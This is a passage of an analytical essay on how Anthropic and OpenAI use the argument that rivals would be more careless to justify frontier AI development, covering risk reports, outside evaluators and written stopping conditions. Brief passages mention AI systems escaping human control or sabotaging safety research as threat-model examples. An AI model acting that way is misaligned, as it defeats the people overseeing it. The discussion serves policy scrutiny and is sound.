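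Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains an unusually explicit procedure for this. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems look less risky given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. If it relies on this argument to proceed when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must approve the report.

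This covers most of the premises of the worse-rival argument, and Anthropic deserves credit for it. But a company could use test scores to prove that a rival will soon have an equally capable model, and then simply assume that the rival will handle it worse, which test scores can't establish. Vagueness isn't always a sign of bad faith, either, because nobody can yet say exactly how a superintelligent AI would fail.

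An outsider with no money or career at stake can look at the same evidence without hoping for a particular answer. If she agrees with the builder, the builder's view is less likely to be wishful thinking. Under Anthropic's policy, people who review its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone there. But Anthropic is required to commission a full outside review only when a report covers its most capable models and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

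One outside check produced a result Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls to slow down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help others speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent the public from checking METR's reasoning.

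Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic can stay independent. He keeps seeing the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. METR's finding in November suggests that the evaluators haven't lost their independence yet. Another weakness is that an evaluator who knows only one company can confirm that it is careful, but not that its rival is careless.

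### Costs, rules and rivals

Any company can say it is concerned about safety, so giving something up is better evidence of that concern. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, besides delaying its next training run, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards can keep up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Dearnaley adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

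Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he writes, circumstances leave it no choice, in ways that aren't obvious. Outsiders who think the company chose freely in those cases will give it too much credit.

A sacrifice can also be real but too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day waiting period almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's call for a slower pace to slowing down to 50. He thinks the driver has to stop the car, and after reading about the 14 days he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50.

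Even a large sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than of good judgement, because people give up a great deal for beliefs that turn out to be false.

Support for binding rules helps to separate builders who want to stop racing from those who want to win, as Freese's case for regulation implies. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes letting the government block both the release of a model and its training inside a company. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz approvingly quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

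Karpf complained in September, before Amodei had detailed these proposals, that everything Amodei suggested would benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring every company to adopt Anthropic's existing tests and audits would cost Anthropic very little. The criticism is fair for compulsory embedded evaluators, which Anthropic already has, but less persuasive for a government power to block training, which could hurt the leading company most.

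A company also risks little by supporting a strict law that nobody expects to pass. How its lobbyists act when a bill is close to a vote is better evidence of its sincerity than an essay by its chief executive. But a company may have honest reasons to oppose a badly written bill.

Another way to test the argument is to swap the names. If Anthropic may build AI because OpenAI would be worse, then OpenAI may build it if Anthropic would be worse. A builder who relies on evidence should be able to say what evidence would entitle a rival to use the same argument. If no evidence would be enough, the builder is probably relying on its good opinion of itself.

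This test can reject a sound use of the argument or pass a self-serving one. A good doctor can rightly claim to be better than a quack without accepting the same claim from the quack. Two careless companies might accept the argument from each other because it allows them both to continue.

### Stopping conditions in writing

Someone who builds a dangerous technology only because of a rival has a reason to stop if the rival gives up, becomes careful or turns out not to exist. Rotblat left Los Alamos for such a reason, though he had never announced it in advance. Announcing such a reason early helps because people can think more clearly about when they ought to stop before they have a fortune at stake, and because others can later see whether they kept their word.

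OpenAI published stopping conditions in its 2018 Charter and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic published its own in successive versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, including those of 2025 and 2026. Amodei added a much shorter stopping condition in his November essay.

| Where it appears | What the company would do | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "stop competing with and start assisting this project" | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building general AI first |
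| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | "halt further development" | A model reaches a Critical level of capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Not train or deploy the model | Anthropic lacks safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic falls short of the required standard while it has a clear lead, or while all its close competitors are demonstrably safe |
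| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | "we would stop" | Anthropic no longer believes that "it is possible to build AI safely" |

In every case, the company itself decides whether the trigger has occurred. It can therefore keep its word by never acknowledging that the trigger has occurred. It can also choose a trigger that will never occur, or stick to one that no longer makes sense. An outsider has to assess the wording of the commitment as well as whether the company has followed it.

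### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI worried in its Charter that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI said it would help a careful project that came close to building AGI first, instead of competing with it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

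The promise follows from the worse-rival argument, which gives a builder no reason to compete with someone equally careful. The promise was also fairly precise about timing. But OpenAI itself would judge whether another project was "value-aligned", and a company that always thinks badly of its rivals would never have to help one.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, sets out five new principles and leaves out the Charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so its status is unclear. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he doesn't say what would begin such a period.

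There is a respectable case for dropping the promise, because if concentrated power is the main danger, helping the leading project win would increase it. Altman now stresses the danger that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is for nobody to have the ring.

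The timing is awkward, though, because by 2026 one of OpenAI's closest rivals was Anthropic, which could plausibly have claimed to be the careful project the Charter describes. Altman also promises in the new principles to be transparent about when, how and why they change, but he doesn't explain there what happened to this one.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a stopping condition based on what a model can do. A model can reach the Critical level by speeding up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks. At that pace, the company could have gone through three generations of models before it was clear that the threshold had been met. A model can also reach this level by being a superhuman AI researcher, and the company might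 recognise the problem sooner if it noticed that it had built one.

The framework also allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival lacks comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had developed or released a system with High or Critical capabilities, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's public summary, mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework also covers a system that a rival has built and not released.

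Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but how reasonable the clause is depends on the danger. If terrorists can already get help from a careless company's model, weaker filters on OpenAI's model might add little danger, so the no-difference argument works fairly well. The argument is weak for loss of control. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of escaping human control, a second, independent system with the same chance would raise the chance of at least one escape to 19%. Yet the clause applies to self-improving AI as well as to biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk should prevent it from using the clause for self-improving AI, if it applies that promise honestly.

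The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet it.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisers judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the clause's strict conditions do not apply to this routine comparison.

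### Anthropic's commitments and its competitors

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, and it repeated the promise in May 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a system in which each level of capability had matching safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not provide them.

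In the meantime, Anthropic loosened some details for reasons unrelated to competitors. From October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. Two months later, it stopped requiring one of its security standards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The promise to pause remained until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

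Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It defends this with the worse-rival argument, saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

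In the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that would be no harder for Anthropic to adopt, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

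The threshold for "highly capable" is demanding. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI would have to be contributing to an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The commitments about competitors may therefore already be relevant.

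But they probably don't require a delay. OpenAI and Google are too close behind for Anthropic to have a clear lead. There is also no strong evidence that every close competitor can contain the risk, since the Future of Life Institute gave companies' plans to do so poor grades. Anthropic has promised to delay if it is far ahead or if its rivals are safe. It has made no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the worse-rival argument describes.

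In that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", an assurance it clarified in April 2026. Its six-week delay seems to have been a voluntary decision of this kind.

### "We would stop"

Amodei's statement in November is broader. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment depends on what the company believes, and he doesn't say there what evidence would change that belief.

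The word "possible" in his statement also makes the belief very hard to give up. Hubinger can put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% and still think somebody could build it safely. A company might even believe safe AI is possible in principle while expecting to fail at its present speed. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position", because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If Mowshowitz is right, this is one of the last beliefs Anthropic would give up.

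Still, Amodei is right that the worse-rival argument fails if nobody can build AI safely, because being more careful than China wouldn't help.

Lifland quotes the statement but disagrees with it, and would put the burden of proof on the builders. He thinks the main goal should be to prevent AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Under his condition, someone who is unsure whether safe AI is achievable would have to wait, even though Amodei's condition would let them continue.

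Anthropic could make its condition much firmer without going as far as Lifland. For example, it could promise to stop training more capable models if, by a fixed date, two of three named evaluators could not rule out that its best model would sabotage safety research. Anthropic might still disagree with the evaluators, but it couldn't deny that the condition had been met.

### A correction or an escape

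People disagree about whether Anthropic was right to give up its promise to pause unilaterally. On the favourable view, it corrected a mistake. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admits that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". If pausing alone would have left the field to careless companies, keeping the promise would have done harm. Changing the promise openly was also more honest than breaking it later under pressure. Anthropic (2026) also announced measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

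Critics argue that Anthropic used the worse-rival argument to remove the stopping condition that had limited that argument. A stopping condition matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a builder has the most to lose by stopping. If close rivals are a reason to drop the condition, it won't restrain the builder when it matters most. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude promises from AI companies are worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

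The argument can become circular. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. In 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise because others might go ahead with weak safeguards. Each company can now cite the other's policy as a reason not to bind itself.

Some details support the critics. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it predicted that a rival would force it to choose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model on its own, which suggests that it had understated its freedom to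 slow down.

Other details support Anthropic. A company that only wanted an excuse would not have needed to require board approval to use it, or to promise a delay once all close competitors were demonstrably safe. But because the promise depends on all of them, a single careless developer with a comparable model could keep it from ever taking effect. Anthropic could strengthen it by agreeing to delay once its two or three closest competitors were safe, even if a weaker one was not.
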